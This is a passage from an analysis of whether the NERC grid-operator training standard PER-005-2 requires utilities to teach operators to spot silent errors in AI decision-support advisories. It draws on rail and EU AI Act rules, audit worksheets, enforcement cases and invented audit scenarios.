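| Locomotive engineers and others who operate trains | How to detect that onboard equipment is not working properly, what to do with the train, and whom to notify |
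| Roadway workers, who work on or near the track | How to recognise system failures and stay safe by other means |

The provision for locomotive engineers, in section 236.927, uses the phrase "means to detect deviations from proper functioning", which nearly defines failure-recognition training. The phrase is not limited to cases where the equipment raises an alarm, so it can also cover errors that trigger none.

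The section for control office staff, whose job most resembles a System Operator's, is narrower. It requires them to learn what to do once the system has failed but does not mention detecting the failure, although the general requirement for failure scenarios still applies to them. A System Operator who reads an advisory also resembles the engineer, since both receive the equipment's output directly and may be the first person able to doubt it.

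The rule requires more when a system drives the train automatically. The railroad's safety plan must identify every hazard that the engineer is supposed to mitigate, and the training must cover all the failure scenarios that affect train operations, including a return to manual driving. Engineers must also keep up their manual skills, for example by driving manually for a four-hour work period or spending at least four hours in a simulator.

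Railroads must also keep a database of safety-relevant hazards found after a product enters service, and report to the regulator if the hazards occur more often than the safety plan allows. Such records would give trainers real failures to teach from. PER-005-2 does not require utilities to keep similar records for decision-support tools.

Both sides can use the rail rule. A utility can point out that the regulator required a formal task analysis and still thought it necessary to mention failure scenarios, which would be redundant if a task analysis always included them. A supporter of the duty can reply that the regulator wrote that the analysis "includes" these scenarios, which treats them as part of a proper analysis. The word could have either meaning. The rail rule also covers a single class of safety equipment, so its drafters could predict which failures would matter, while NERC's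 drafters were writing for all the real-time work of a control room.

### The EU's rules on human oversight

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a useful example of a law written specifically for AI, though it does not govern how North American utilities train their grid operators.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the vendor, must supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limitations, detect when it is not performing as expected, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

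Together, the two articles come close to requiring training in how to recognize failures, but neither prescribes a syllabus. The vendor must make a system's limits understandable, and the utility must use trained people. It is a short inference that the training must cover those limits, but the inference is needed because even a law about AI relies partly on general words such as "training".

#### Whether the rules would cover a grid advisory

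The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them.

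The amendments exclude systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency, automation or convenience. Software that only drafts a report for management would probably fall outside the definition. Describing the line A advisory as a convenience would not be enough to exclude it if a malfunction would endanger health and safety. A severe overload can damage equipment or contribute to a blackout, so an advisory that operators depend on to find overloads has a fair chance of meeting the definition. An advisory that runs alongside the usual test and has no effect on what operators do is less likely to meet it. Whether a tool meets the definition depends largely on how much operators rely on it, as does whether it is part of a listed task under PER-005-2.

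#### When the rules apply

These duties do not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to take effect for electricity in August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. A system already in service by then will be exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

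The European Union also relaxed a broader training duty in the same amendments. Article 4 had required organisations to ensure that staff who work with any AI system have enough AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level. Lawmakers gave the compliance burden, particularly on smaller companies, as one reason for the change. They kept the specific training duty for high-risk systems by leaving Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

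### What follows from the silence of PER-005-2

A utility can use these rules to make its objection more precise. It can argue that when regulators want staff to learn how equipment falls short, they say so, as they did in PRC-001, the rail rule and, less directly, the AI Act. PER-005-2 does not mention the errors of decision-support tools, so on this argument the standard does not require training on them.

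A subject's absence from R1's text reveals very little about whether training must cover it. R1 does not mention voltage control, switching or restoring power after a blackout, and if every unmentioned subject were excluded, the required training programme would have no content. R1 sets a method for developing training, and the analysis done under that method determines the subjects. R1 also does not name protection systems, but NERC told FERC that training under R1 must include them.

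A utility could rely on the drafting history instead. The blackout task force's recommendation on abnormal automation was never included in the standard. In a paperwork filing on the first version of PER-005, FERC wrote that the proposed standard improved existing standards "rather than creating entirely new training requirements". The utility might argue that training on automation errors would have been an entirely new requirement.

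This version of the argument is better because it relies on a specific proposal that was available to the drafters. But the orders contain no record that anyone considered and rejected the recommendation, and a summary in a paperwork filing is a poor guide to the limits of a standard. The remark is also consistent with a duty that covers new tools, because a requirement to train operators for their tasks can stay the same while the tasks and the equipment change.

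A railroad must develop failure scenarios for its train control system even if its trainers see no need for them. PER-005-2 does not mention an advisory's errors, so a utility can leave them out of its training if a reasonable analysis shows no need to teach them. The standard also sets no minimum number of exercises on such errors. Anyone who claims that a utility broke R1 must show what a listed task required, not just that the training omitted a subject.

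Naming the subject in a standard would remove much of this uncertainty, but it could take years. NERC filed its petition for PER-006-1 in September 2016, and the standard took effect in April 2021, after a delay because of COVID-19. An advisory could go through several versions in that time. A method-based standard can cover each new version, but it leaves the utility to judge what its operators need to know before any regulator does.

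## What verification and yearly evaluation add

A utility that leaves the advisory's errors out of its first analysis may still discover the omission later. R3 requires it to check that each operator can do each listed task, R4 requires some utilities to train operators on a simulator, and part 1.4 of R1 requires every utility under R1 to evaluate its System Operator training each year. None of these provisions mentions decision-support tools, so they lead a utility to cover an advisory's errors in training only if it comes across evidence of them.

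### Checking that an operator can do the task

Under R3, a utility must verify "at least once" that each operator can perform each task assigned to them. If a supervisor checked an operator on the line A task in 2017, the utility never has to repeat the check unless the task changes, in which case part 3.1 gives it six months to verify everyone who performs the task. An advisory that alters what operators do or need to know has probably changed the task.

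If the advisory replaces the usual test results for line A on 1 March 2027, the utility has until about 1 September to verify that its operators can perform the modified task. PER-005-2 does not prohibit them from using the advisory in the meantime, so they could rely on it for six months before the utility checks whether they can do the task.

NERC does not prescribe a method for the check. The evidence can be a record with the operator's name and the date, a supervisor's check sheet or the result of a learning assessment. R3 does not require the record to describe the conditions during the check. A supervisor could write "kept line A within its limit: yes" without noting whether the advisory was right that day.

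It probably was. Suppose one prediction in 200 is badly wrong, and a supervisor watches an operator use 20 predictions during a shift. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 is wrong is

1 − (199/200)²⁰ ≈ 0.095

or a little under 10%. Even then, the supervisor is looking at the same display and may not notice. To find out how an operator handles a wrong prediction, the utility will usually have to stage one.

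A utility could argue that R3 does not require this, because every check covers only some conditions. A supervisor who watches an operator relieve an overload in July has not seen that operator do it in an ice storm, and nobody thinks R3 requires a check in every kind of weather. The words "at least once" also suggest that one good demonstration is enough.

The comparison with the weather is imperfect, because an operator who can relieve an overload in July can probably do it in January with much the same skill. Reading a correct prediction and doubting a wrong one are different skills, as the spacecraft experiment suggested. While the advisory is right, an operator who always compares its outages with the log will get the same result as one who never does. A check made only when the advisory is right is therefore poor evidence that either operator could keep line A within its limit when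 the advisory has missed the outage of line C. NERC took a similar view of verification in its 2016 petition on protection systems.

But R3 alone is unlikely to expose a gap in the analysis. Training staff normally design the check from the same analysis as the lessons, so if they overlooked the advisory's errors in the lessons, they will probably overlook them in the check. NERC's rationale describes R3 as a chance to create a baseline for assessing training needs, but a baseline measured only with a working advisory will show no need for training in recognizing failures.

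### The simulator requirement

A simulator is the obvious place to stage a wrong prediction, but R4 does not apply to every utility. It covers utilities under R1 and R2 that either control facilities with an established Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit (IROL), which could lead to cascading failures if exceeded, or have protection systems or operating guides to deal with IROL violations. A utility that newly meets these criteria has 12 months to comply. For example, ERCOT identified two new IROLs on power imports into far west Texas in September 2025, according to Texas RE's *Assessment of Reliability Performance*. A transmission operator that first came under R4 because of them would have had until about September 2026.

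The 1,000 MVA limit on line A may be an ordinary operating limit. If the utility has no IROL, it does not need a simulator.

R4 requires emergency training with technology that "replicates the operational behavior" of the bulk electric system. NERC explains in its rationale that R4 mandates specific training technologies and does not require training on IROLs, even though those limits determine who must comply. It would therefore be hard to read R4 as requiring a tool-failure scenario.

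R4 also requires the simulation technology to replicate the grid's behaviour, but not the control room's software. Operators could therefore complete all their R4 training on a compliant simulator that lacks the advisory. That training would help them maintain the skills they need when the advisory is unavailable, but it would not teach them to notice when the advisory is wrong. However, a utility that already owns a simulator would have trouble arguing that exercises with a wrong prediction are impractical.

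Federal and industry staff have recommended something closer to a tool-failure scenario. In 2021, FERC announced a joint report by its staff, NERC and the regional entities on how control rooms assess the grid after losing data or tools. The staff had talked with nine reliability coordinators and transmission operators. Calhoun and Thiry (2021) presented the findings in *Real-time Assessments*, including a recommendation for accurate backup plans "with related training programs". They advised utilities to define when the backup plan starts, for example after 10 or 15 minutes, and to train and drill on it.

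A time limit of this kind works when a tool stops, because someone can see when the limit should start. For a silent error, the more useful questions from Calhoun and Thiry are how a utility identifies stale data and when it can no longer rely on its state estimator's solution. A utility could ask both questions about an advisory and turn the answers into exercises, although R4 does not require this.

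### What the yearly evaluation requires

Part 1.4 requires the utility to evaluate its programme each calendar year "to identify any needed changes" and to implement the changes it identifies. NERC lists a failure to do either as a violation. Part 1.4 sets no deadline for implementing a change.

The word "needed" could mean that the utility thinks a change is necessary, or that the change is actually necessary. The second meaning fits the sentence better, since a utility can only identify a need that already exists. But the duty to implement covers only "the changes identified". A utility that overlooks a need may have evaluated its training poorly, but it hasn't failed to implement an identified change.

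### The overload on line A, carried forward

Suppose the invented overload happens on 12 May 2027. At 14:00 the operator reads the advisory's prediction of 940 MVA and accepts its recommendation to do nothing. Line B does fail this time, at 14:20, and the loading on line A rises to 1,060 MVA. An alarm sounds, and the operator redispatches generation and brings line A back within its limit 12 minutes later.

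An engineer then reviews the event. The outage log had shown line C out of service since 13:50, but the advisory had treated it as available. In the report, the engineer records the stale data and notes that the operator accepted the prediction without checking the log. The utility evaluates its training in November.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Duty under PER-005-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | The operator accepts the wrong recommendation | No new duty, though R1 already required the training if a reasonable analysis would have shown the need |
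| 20 May | The engineer reports the cause | No separate duty to act on the report, but the utility now has evidence of a need |
| 15 November | The training staff evaluate the programme | They must identify any needed changes |
| 22 November | They conclude that operators should learn to compare the advisory's outages with the log | The utility must make that change |

The duty is clearest from 22 November, when the training staff put the need in writing. The utility has then identified a change to its training and must implement it, even if its original analysis was reasonable and "systematic approach" prescribes no content.

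Whether the utility complies on 15 November is less certain. If the training staff have the engineer's report and never consider it, the utility will find it hard to say that it evaluated the programme to find needed changes. If they consider it and decide that the existing training is adequate, they have done the evaluation, even if the decision is wrong.

Timing can also weaken the duty. A utility that had finished its 2027 evaluation in January could wait until December 2028 for the next one, 19 months after the overload. The duty to implement also depends on what the utility identifies, so a frank evaluation creates more obligations than a vague one. A recommendation to "remind operators of good practice" commits the utility to very little.

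### Concluding that the remedy is a software fix

The training staff might reasonably decide that the problem is in the software. Suppose that by October the vendor has added an automatic check that blanks the prediction when the advisory's outages differ from the log, and the utility has confirmed that the check works. The utility can then conclude that its operators need no practice in finding stale outages. Part 1.4 concerns changes to the training programme, so the utility would have no change to implement under it.

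This conclusion is much weaker if the vendor promises the fix only for the following spring. Operators could face the same error all winter, and a short exercise would protect them in the meantime. The fix also would not prevent wrong predictions made from correct outage data.

The fix may require a short lesson on the blank field. If the fix changes the task enough, the six-month period under R3 starts again. A software fix can therefore replace training on recognizing failures with a smaller amount of training on operating the tool.

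### NERC's figures on failures of energy management systems

NERC tracks failures of the older software but does not publish a count of advisory errors. Utilities had 42 reportable events involving energy management systems in 2024, up from 33 in 2023, according to NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025). None of the 42 caused a loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load, and the trend from 2020 to 2024 was downward.

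In 27 of the 2024 events, a control room completely lost the ability to monitor or control the grid. Ten involved the loss of the state estimator or of contingency analysis, which tests what would happen if equipment failed. There were six of these in 2023. The main contributor was the modelling of neighbouring systems, where utilities face a greater risk of inaccurate data and mistakes about how the network is connected. The mistake about line C is of the same kind.

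Over the five years, the average outage lasted 77 minutes, and NERC calculated that the systems were available 99.992% of the time, or all but about 42 minutes a year for each system. Texas RE reviewed five losses at transmission operators' control facilities in 2025, which lasted about 79 minutes on average.

These numbers show that the software was almost always running, but a tool that gives a plausible wrong answer still counts as available. Texas RE also reports that ERCOT's state estimator converged more than 99.98% of the time in 2025, but convergence means only that the estimator reached a solution, which can rest on bad data.

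NERC groups the contributors to these failures under software, communications, facilities and maintenance, with no separate group for training. Software was the largest group over the five years. NERC's remedies are mostly technical, such as better testing, redundant communication paths and regular reviews of settings. It also recommends tools and training for in-house staff who troubleshoot the software. Only one remedy concerns what System Operators know. After a utility replaced a failed clock and set up the time signal incorrectly, NERC wrote that operators and support staff must understand the consequences of that mistake.

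### Two published lessons on missing and wrong results

NERC also publishes short accounts of individual events, which it calls lessons learned. The American Public Power Association (2026) reported that NERC's latest annual review recommended continuing to publish them. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced one in June on a failover of SCADA, the system that gathers grid measurements. Two older lessons show that utilities have responded differently to a missing result than to a wrong one.

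#### March 2015: no result

A utility's state estimator failed to reach a solution for 37 minutes, which also left operators without contingency analysis, according to NERC's *Importance of State Estimator Save Cases and Troubleshooting Guide* (2015). They could still see measurements and operate equipment, and their reliability coordinator's tools kept working. The utility never found the root cause because its software had not been saving the data engineers needed to investigate.

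As part of the remedy, the utility wrote a troubleshooting guide for its System Operators and gave them refresher training. NERC recommended that other utilities provide clear guidance and training on state estimator failures, with periodic refreshers that review recent failed solutions. The operators already knew that something had failed, and the training concerned what to do next, so it was failure-recognition training only in a limited sense.

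#### April 2022: a wrong result

The other lesson is much closer to the line A example. In *NERC Lessons Learned*, a presentation for the grid operator PJM, Hatch (2022) describes a utility that had just installed a new model of its network. A software problem then allowed the state estimator to keep solving with power measurements that had stopped updating. The software kept producing results, including those of contingency analysis, but they were questionable. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* dates the lesson to 13 April 2022.

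The vendor supplied a workaround, and the utility set up a test environment that mimicked the live system. The utility also added alerts for analogue measurements that have not updated for 15 minutes and digital ones that have not updated for an hour. Hatch lists better indicators for System Operators among the lessons but does not name training as a cause or a remedy.

The alerts are a sensible fix, and they show how a utility can add a warning for an error that previously gave none. But whether a line is in service is normally a digital measurement, so a stale status could mislead operators for up to an hour before the alert. Until then, they would have to find the error some other way.

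#### What a utility can take from them

A NERC lesson from September 2023 suggests that some wrong outputs are easier to catch because they affect the grid. After a routine model update, software at one utility sent invalid instructions to its generators, and the difference between the utility's planned and actual power exchanges moved outside its expected range. An advisory's wrong prediction about the loss of line B has no such effect while line B stays in service.

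Operators who know that a result is wrong may also have a simple fallback. NERC's *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020) describes a utility that lost its state estimator and used a backup tool based on line outage distribution factors. Each factor is the share of one line's power that moves to another line when the first fails, like the 0.7 in the line A example. The utility also asked its reliability coordinator to watch for dangerous failures until the main tools returned.

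NERC states at the end of the 2015 document that the lessons create no new requirements. They still matter to a yearly evaluation because a utility can learn from another's event. Since April 2022, utilities have had a published example of control-room software that kept producing results from stale data. Training staff who evaluate a programme for an advisory could reasonably ask whether their operators would notice this failure.

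These events give the duty only limited support. NERC named operator training as a remedy when a result was missing, but the wrong result in 2022 led mainly to changes in software and testing. A utility that responded to the line A overload with a software fix would be following ordinary industry practice.

### Evaluations that miss silent errors

If line B stays in service in the line A example, no alarm sounds and no engineer writes a report, so the training staff must evaluate the programme from whatever other evidence they have. NERC's examples of suitable evidence include observations by instructors, feedback from trainees and supervisors, course evaluations, learning assessments and internal audits.

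Most of this evidence concerns what the course already covers. Suppose 20 operators take the lesson on the advisory's display, rate it 4.6 out of 5 and average 96% on a test that covers only reading the display. The training staff find nothing to change. Trainees who have never heard of stale outages will not complain that the lesson omitted them, so the utility can repeat this evaluation every year with the same result.

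This objection largely defeats the argument that part 1.4 is a way to find silent errors. A utility that relies on course feedback and test scores is using the kinds of evidence NERC suggests, and it would be hard to call that a violation merely because a better method exists. The guidelines partly answer the objection, because they say that a systematic approach determines whether training is effective, and high marks for reading a display do not show that operators can keep line A within its limit.

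The list of evidence is also open-ended, so a utility can use better evidence, such as a simulator exercise in which an instructor stages the missing outage. If 8 of the 20 operators accepted 940 MVA, the training staff would have a learning assessment that identified a need, and part 1.4 would require the utility to make any training changes the staff decided were necessary.

A utility can also use past predictions to evaluate its training. In the earlier example, a utility reviewed 2,000 of its advisory's predictions and found 40 errors of more than 50 MVA. It could also look up what operators did each time. If they had acted on 34 of the 40 without checking, the utility would know that its training was not working, even though no line had overloaded. PER-005-2 does not require this comparison. But a utility that relies on the advisory in its real-time assessments already needs a procedure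 for judging the quality of that analysis under TOP-010 or IRO-018, and the records from that procedure may show the errors. Once the training staff have those records, they cannot plausibly say they found no sign of a problem if they looked only at course feedback.

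## What auditors check and what satisfies them

An auditor may be unable to prove that a utility violated R1, or may never look for the violation. The three premises concern only what R1 requires. To prove a violation over line A, an auditor would have to show that operators rely on the advisory's prediction, that they lack the skill to doubt it, and that a reasonable analysis would have found the gap. The utility holds most of that evidence and may never have written it down. Whether an auditor looks for it depends on the regional entity's priorities and, to some extent, on the audit worksheet.

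### NERC's worksheet for R1

NERC's draft worksheet for PER-005-2 dates from January 2014, five months before FERC approved the standard, so the form in use today may differ. NERC was still revising the draft, and had moved transmission owners from R1, where the October 2013 version placed them with everyone else (NERC, 2013), to a requirement of their own. The steps for R1 follow R1's numbered parts.

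| Part of R1 | Evidence NERC requests | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, task list | The list and the documented method behind it | Whether the utility made the list by that method |
| 1.1.1, review of the list | A memo, meeting minutes or a dated list | Whether the utility reviewed the list each calendar year |
| 1.2, training materials | Samples that the auditor asks for | Whether the materials support the task list |
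| 1.3, delivery | A chart of System Operators and their tasks, a list of training delivered, and attendance logs for a sample of sessions | Whether selected operators attended training for their tasks |
| 1.4, yearly evaluation | A memo, minutes or similar, and a list of needed changes | Whether the evaluation took place and the changes reached the training programme |

The advisory is most likely to come up when the auditor compares the materials with the task list. Suppose the auditor samples the lesson for line A, which teaches operators to read the prediction, compare it with 1,000 MVA and respond. The lesson clearly supports the entry "keep line A within its limit for the loss of line B". An auditor who has only those two documents would probably be satisfied.

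The missing skill would show up in the task analysis, but NERC lists neither the task analysis nor learning objectives among the evidence for R1. NERC's *System Personnel Training* (2009) shows that the first version of the standard required utilities to make their learning objectives available for inspection. An auditor could have noticed then that no objective for line A mentioned a wrong prediction. Many lesson plans still state their objectives, but an auditor who wants a separate set now has to ask for it.

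Attendance records are even less informative. They can show that an operator went to a session called "Using the advisory" on 4 March, but not whether anyone there mentioned stale outages. The check on yearly evaluation is more useful because the auditor starts from the utility's own list of needed changes and looks for each one in the materials. If the training staff wrote in November that operators should compare outages with the log, an auditor can easily check whether the lesson now includes this.

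NERC also requires auditors to evaluate whether the overall programme assesses training needs, conducts the training and evaluates its effectiveness, though they may not hold a utility to ADDIE or any other framework. They must do this even though, according to the draft, the numbered parts of R1 already address the elements of a systematic approach. An auditor therefore has good grounds to ask how the utility worked out what its operators needed to learn, but the draft does not specify how thorough the answer has to be.

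The worksheet is not binding on auditors or utilities. NERC warns that a utility that supplies everything on it has not necessarily complied, and that auditors may ask for more. A utility may also offer different evidence.

### How deep an audit goes

How much auditors check depends on risk, and ranges from leaving R1 out of the audit to reviewing the training records of every System Operator. NERC tells auditors to do more where a violation would put the grid at greater risk, and the draft note on transmission owners adds weak management practices as a reason to check more.

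Audits usually rely on samples. ReliabilityFirst, a regional entity, describes its procedure for operations and planning standards in *Attachment C* (2021). The utility lists all items of a certain kind, the auditor picks some, and the utility supplies the evidence for those. ReliabilityFirst still starts its reviews this way, and its *Tech Talk with RF April 2026* (2026) announced forms updated to match the current standards.

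If a utility has 120 lessons, one of which covers the advisory, and the auditor picks 12 at random, the chance of seeing that lesson is 12 ÷ 120, or 10%. An auditor who knows the control room has new software would presumably pick the lesson on purpose, but nothing in NERC's draft prompts the auditor to ask what software operators use.

Some regional entities also look beyond the requirements. In its audit notice template, MRO, which covers much of the middle of the continent, asks for a questionnaire on the utility's internal compliance programme as well as the worksheets. WECC, the regional entity for the West, tells utilities they often need controls beyond those built into a standard, including checks "to make sure nothing is missed". For an advisory, such a control might be a rule that nobody installs new control-room software until the training staff have reviewed the tasks it affects.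 Not having this rule doesn't violate R1, but an auditor might well suggest it.

### Alberta's form from 2026

Alberta's grid operator, AESO, issued a more recent form, the *Alberta Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet*, in April 2026. It applies to Alberta's own version of the training standard. The cover says that version took effect in December 2019, which conflicts with the July 2029 date mentioned earlier, so it is unclear whether auditors already use the form. Some of its notes, such as the one on rewording a task for clarification, repeat NERC's 2014 draft almost word for word. AESO, like NERC in that draft, does not require utilities to use ADDIE.

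AESO checks "used a systematic approach" under R1 separately from each numbered part. Its auditors also verify that the programme has plans for both initial and continuing training, although R1 mentions neither. This matches FERC's 2010 view that any systematic approach includes continual training, and it shows that AESO's audit form uses the phrase to cover more than the numbered parts. The suggested evidence is also broader and includes design notes and course design documents, where a decision to leave an advisory's errors out of the training would be easier to see.

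AESO's strongest language is about the analysis phase, which it calls "the foundational element of a systematic approach". It warns that undocumented methods may suggest that a utility did not sufficiently use a systematic approach. If that note applied to R1, an Alberta utility with no record of how it analysed the line A task would have some difficulty showing that it complied.

But AESO put the note under R5, which covers support staff, and left the notes space under R1 blank. It may have done so because R1 spells out a task list, materials, delivery and evaluation, which give auditors something definite to check at each step. R5 relies much more on the phrase "systematic approach", so auditors need to be told what that involves. The phrase should mean much the same thing in both requirements, and a supporter of the duty can fairly say that analysis is no less fundamental for System Operators.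 A utility can answer that AESO could have put the note under R1 but did not.

### Which failures the severity table covers

When a regional entity finds a violation, it uses the table at the back of PER-005-2 to rate how badly the utility missed the requirement. This severity level is separate from the requirement's risk rating. Neither R1 nor R3 has an entry at the lowest of the four severity levels.

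| Level | R1, training programme | R3, capability verification |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No yearly review of the task list, no yearly evaluation, or identified changes not implemented | The utility verified at least 90% of its operators, but not all |
| High | No systematic approach, or materials not based on the task list | The utility verified 70% to 90%, or missed the six-month deadline for a new or modified task |
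| Severe | No task list, or no delivery of training based on it | The utility verified less than 70% |

Under R3, the severity level depends partly on the share of operators a utility has verified on all their tasks. For a utility with 20 operators, the level is moderate if it has verified 19 of them (95%), high if it has verified 15 (75%), and severe if it has verified 13 (65%).

R1 has no such scale for the quality of training, and no entry for a badly written learning objective, a shallow analysis, an unrealistic exercise or an omitted subject. An auditor who wanted to cite the missing lesson on stale outages would probably have to use "failed to use a systematic approach", which is rated high.

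That entry is all or nothing. If a utility analysed 60 tasks well and overlooked the advisory in one, it would be harsh to say that it failed to use a systematic approach, but the table has no milder entry for a poor analysis of one task. An auditor therefore has a reason to write a recommendation rather than find a violation. The duty still applies, but the gap in the table probably makes auditors less willing to enforce it.

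### Penalties under the first version of the standard

There appears to be no published penalty under PER-005-2. The closest cases fall under PER-005-1, and the law firm White & Case summarises them in its *NERC Case Notes*.

The most informative case involves the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency with about 15,000 circuit miles of transmission lines in the Pacific Northwest. WECC audited it in October 2013. The auditors compared Bonneville's task list with its definition of a reliability-related task, interviewed System Operators, and found that the list left out key tasks the operators performed. They called the list "severely deficient". Because Bonneville had not listed those tasks, it also could not show that it had verified its operators' ability to do them.

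WECC confirmed that Bonneville had long delivered training that went beyond the tasks on its list, and treated this as a reason to rate the risk as moderate. Bonneville paid no penalty. The case shows that auditors can check what operators do on shift as well as the documents, and that having some task list is not enough. But the missing items were tasks, and nothing in the summary suggests that WECC would have objected to a list that covered every task without naming the software.

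Rochester Public Utilities, in Minnesota, could not prove that it had trained operators on eight of its 12 listed tasks. It offered daily logs showing that its operators had carried out those tasks, but the regional entity, MRO, did not accept the logs as evidence of training or of verified capability. Rochester paid $10,000. By the same reasoning, a year of use without an incident would not prove that a utility had trained its operators to question the advisory.

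White & Case also list DTE Electric under this standard, but the facts concern untested relays, which fall under a maintenance standard with a similar number. An entry for Associated Electric Cooperative gives no facts.

### Older cases about tools and missing content

Unlike Bonneville and Rochester, several earlier cases depended on a new tool or a subject missing from a lesson. They arose under PER-002-0, an older standard that FERC agreed in 2010 to retire (Balch & Bingham, *FERC Issues Order approving PER Personnel Performance, Training and Qualifications*, 2010). The facts and amounts below come from White & Case's *NERC Case Notes* on that standard.

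The best example involving a new tool comes from Southern California Edison. In autumn 2008 it replaced its energy management system and telecommunications network, which changed the procedure for cutting off customers in an emergency. About a month later, a fire on a neighbouring utility's equipment put a 500-kilovolt line out of service and overloaded another path. Edison had not finished training its staff, and an operator followed the old procedure, cutting less load than California ISO had requested. NERC found that about 1.5% of Edison's operating personnel had not received the training, and the penalty was $5,000.

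At the Sacramento Municipal Utility District, an operator did not adequately understand how the energy management system displayed and controlled circuit breakers. The violation was discovered after a substation lost its control voltage in December 2008. The utility paid $100,000 for six violations, including this one.

Both cases concern training in how to operate a tool. Edison's operator didn't know a new procedure, and Sacramento's didn't understand a display that, as far as the summary shows, was working as intended. The cases support the claim that a utility must train operators when control-room software changes their work, but not that it must teach them to notice when the software is wrong.

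A case involving American Electric Power (AEP) is closer to line A because the outcome depended on the content of the lessons. After several lines failed in southwest Michigan in June 2010, ReliabilityFirst found that AEP's training did not cover relieving actual thermal overloads. The training presented load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off customers, as an option for a threatened overload, although it was sometimes required. AEP's operators held NERC certificates and had received high-level training on load shedding, but ReliabilityFirst still found a violation. AEP paid $225,000 for ten violations.

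The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power was cited without any incident, after WECC's auditors found that it could not show it had trained staff on losing the functions of the control centre. Of these cases, this one comes closest to training on failed tools, although operators would normally know that they had lost their control centre.

PER-002-0 explicitly required utilities to have adequately trained operating personnel, so an operator's mistake could itself suggest a violation. PER-005-2 does not state this requirement. PER-002-0 also required training objectives that covered the knowledge and competencies needed in normal, emergency and restoration conditions. More than a dozen utilities violated the standard because their objectives were missing or inadequate, often without being penalised. Two subsidiaries of the aluminium company Alcoa had little more than a statement that their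 programme was "necessary to assure requisite skills are taught".

These older cases therefore cannot show that leaving an advisory's errors out of training violates R1 today. They do show that regulators could judge what training covered, and mostly did so after something had gone wrong. The Edison, Sacramento and AEP cases all came to light through investigations of incidents. PER-005-2 also provides for investigations, along with spot checks, self-reports and complaints, but a silent error that causes no overload is unlikely to prompt any of them.

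### What the public record leaves out

The lack of a published case on an advisory is weak evidence that no duty exists, because few control rooms have used decision-support tools for long and cases take time. FERC's order on Bonneville, for example, came five years after the audit.

Many violations also never lead to a penalty notice. At WECC, enforcement staff screen and review a finding before choosing how to resolve it. They can settle the case or, if the violation is less serious, use a compliance exception or the "find, fix, track" process, which normally carry no penalty. NERC publishes short summaries of these less serious cases, such as one about a utility that had missed six-year checks on its batteries and breakers (NERC, 2019). Law-firm notes on penalties miss some of these cases, and some of the notices they do cover withhold the utility's name.

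Recommendations are even less visible, since a utility that receives one has not violated anything. An auditor may already have advised a utility to teach its operators about an advisory's errors, but a collection of penalties would not include that advice.

### Three invented audits

The three transmission operators below are invented. At each, 20 System Operators rely on the advisory's predicted loading for line A. That prediction replaced the older test results in March 2027. None of the three companies has software or an engineer checking the advisory's outages. Auditors arrive in June 2028 to audit both R1 and R3.

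Each audit could end in a violation, a recommendation or neither. AESO's form has separate boxes for findings, areas of concern, recommendations and positive observations. A recommendation creates no duty by itself, but it gives the training staff written notice of a possible need, which they would find hard to ignore at the next yearly evaluation.

#### A task list that never mentions the advisory

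The first utility's list includes the task "keep line A within its limit for the loss of line B". Experienced operators compiled the list in a workshop, as the utility's method requires, and the utility reviewed it in 2027. The lesson for this task dates from 2022 and teaches operators to use the energy management system. Operators learned the advisory from a one-hour vendor demonstration.

On the documents alone, an auditor would probably find no violation of R1, because the list follows the method, the lesson supports the list, and the attendance logs are complete. An auditor who learns about the advisory might recommend that the utility record which tools operators use for each task.

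Interviews could change this if several operators say that they no longer open the older test results, because the auditor would then have evidence that the lesson describes a way of working that no longer exists. The case would still differ from Bonneville, because the task is on the list. To find a violation of R1, the auditor would have to conclude that the 2022 analysis was no longer reasonable and that an updated one would have shown a need to recognise stale outages. That conclusion could well be right, but neither worksheet explains how to make the technical judgment it requires, so the auditor seems more likely to record an area of concern than a violation.

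R3 is simpler for the auditor to apply. If the advisory modified the task in March 2027, the utility had until about September to verify all 20 operators again. It has no record of doing so, which would be a high-severity violation. The utility could argue that the task had not changed, but the new source of the figure would weaken that argument.

Even if auditors find a violation of R3, the utility might not train operators to recognize when the advisory fails. It could correct the violation by having a supervisor watch each operator use the advisory on an ordinary day, when its predictions are right.

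#### An analysis that lists error recognition and a lesson that omits it

The second utility updated its analysis when it introduced the advisory. Under the line A task, the training staff wrote that operators must "recognise when the advisory's outages differ from the outage log". Their lesson covers only the menus, the prediction and how to respond to a recommendation. Nobody recorded why it leaves out recognising when the outages differ.

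An auditor would likely find a violation of R1 here, at the high level. The utility itself identified a skill that its operators needed and then taught something else, so the auditor doesn't have to decide what a reasonable analysis would show. Even on the method reading, the utility failed to follow its own approach.

The utility would not be in violation if it had a record showing that the operators already had the skill, for example because all 20 had found a staged error in an exercise. Without one, its best defence is that part 1.2 requires materials based on the task list, and the lesson concerns a listed task. But part 1.2 also requires materials to follow the utility's own training programme, and R1 requires a systematic approach to the whole programme.

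If the training staff had identified the need in the yearly evaluation instead, the rating would be moderate, because the utility would have failed to implement an identified change. But Part 1.4 sets no deadline, so if they wrote the note in November 2027 and had scheduled the new lesson for September 2028, the auditor might only recommend an earlier date.

The auditor may never see the analysis unless the utility submits it. Many utilities would, because it is the most natural proof of a systematic approach. This gives utilities a reason not to analyse the advisory, since one that analysed it honestly is easier to cite than one that never considered it. AESO's warning about undocumented methods would weaken that incentive if auditors applied it to System Operators.

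The utility could still face a small penalty or none. If no overload had occurred and the utility added the lesson promptly, the regional entity might well use one of the processes for less serious cases.

#### Training that covers both

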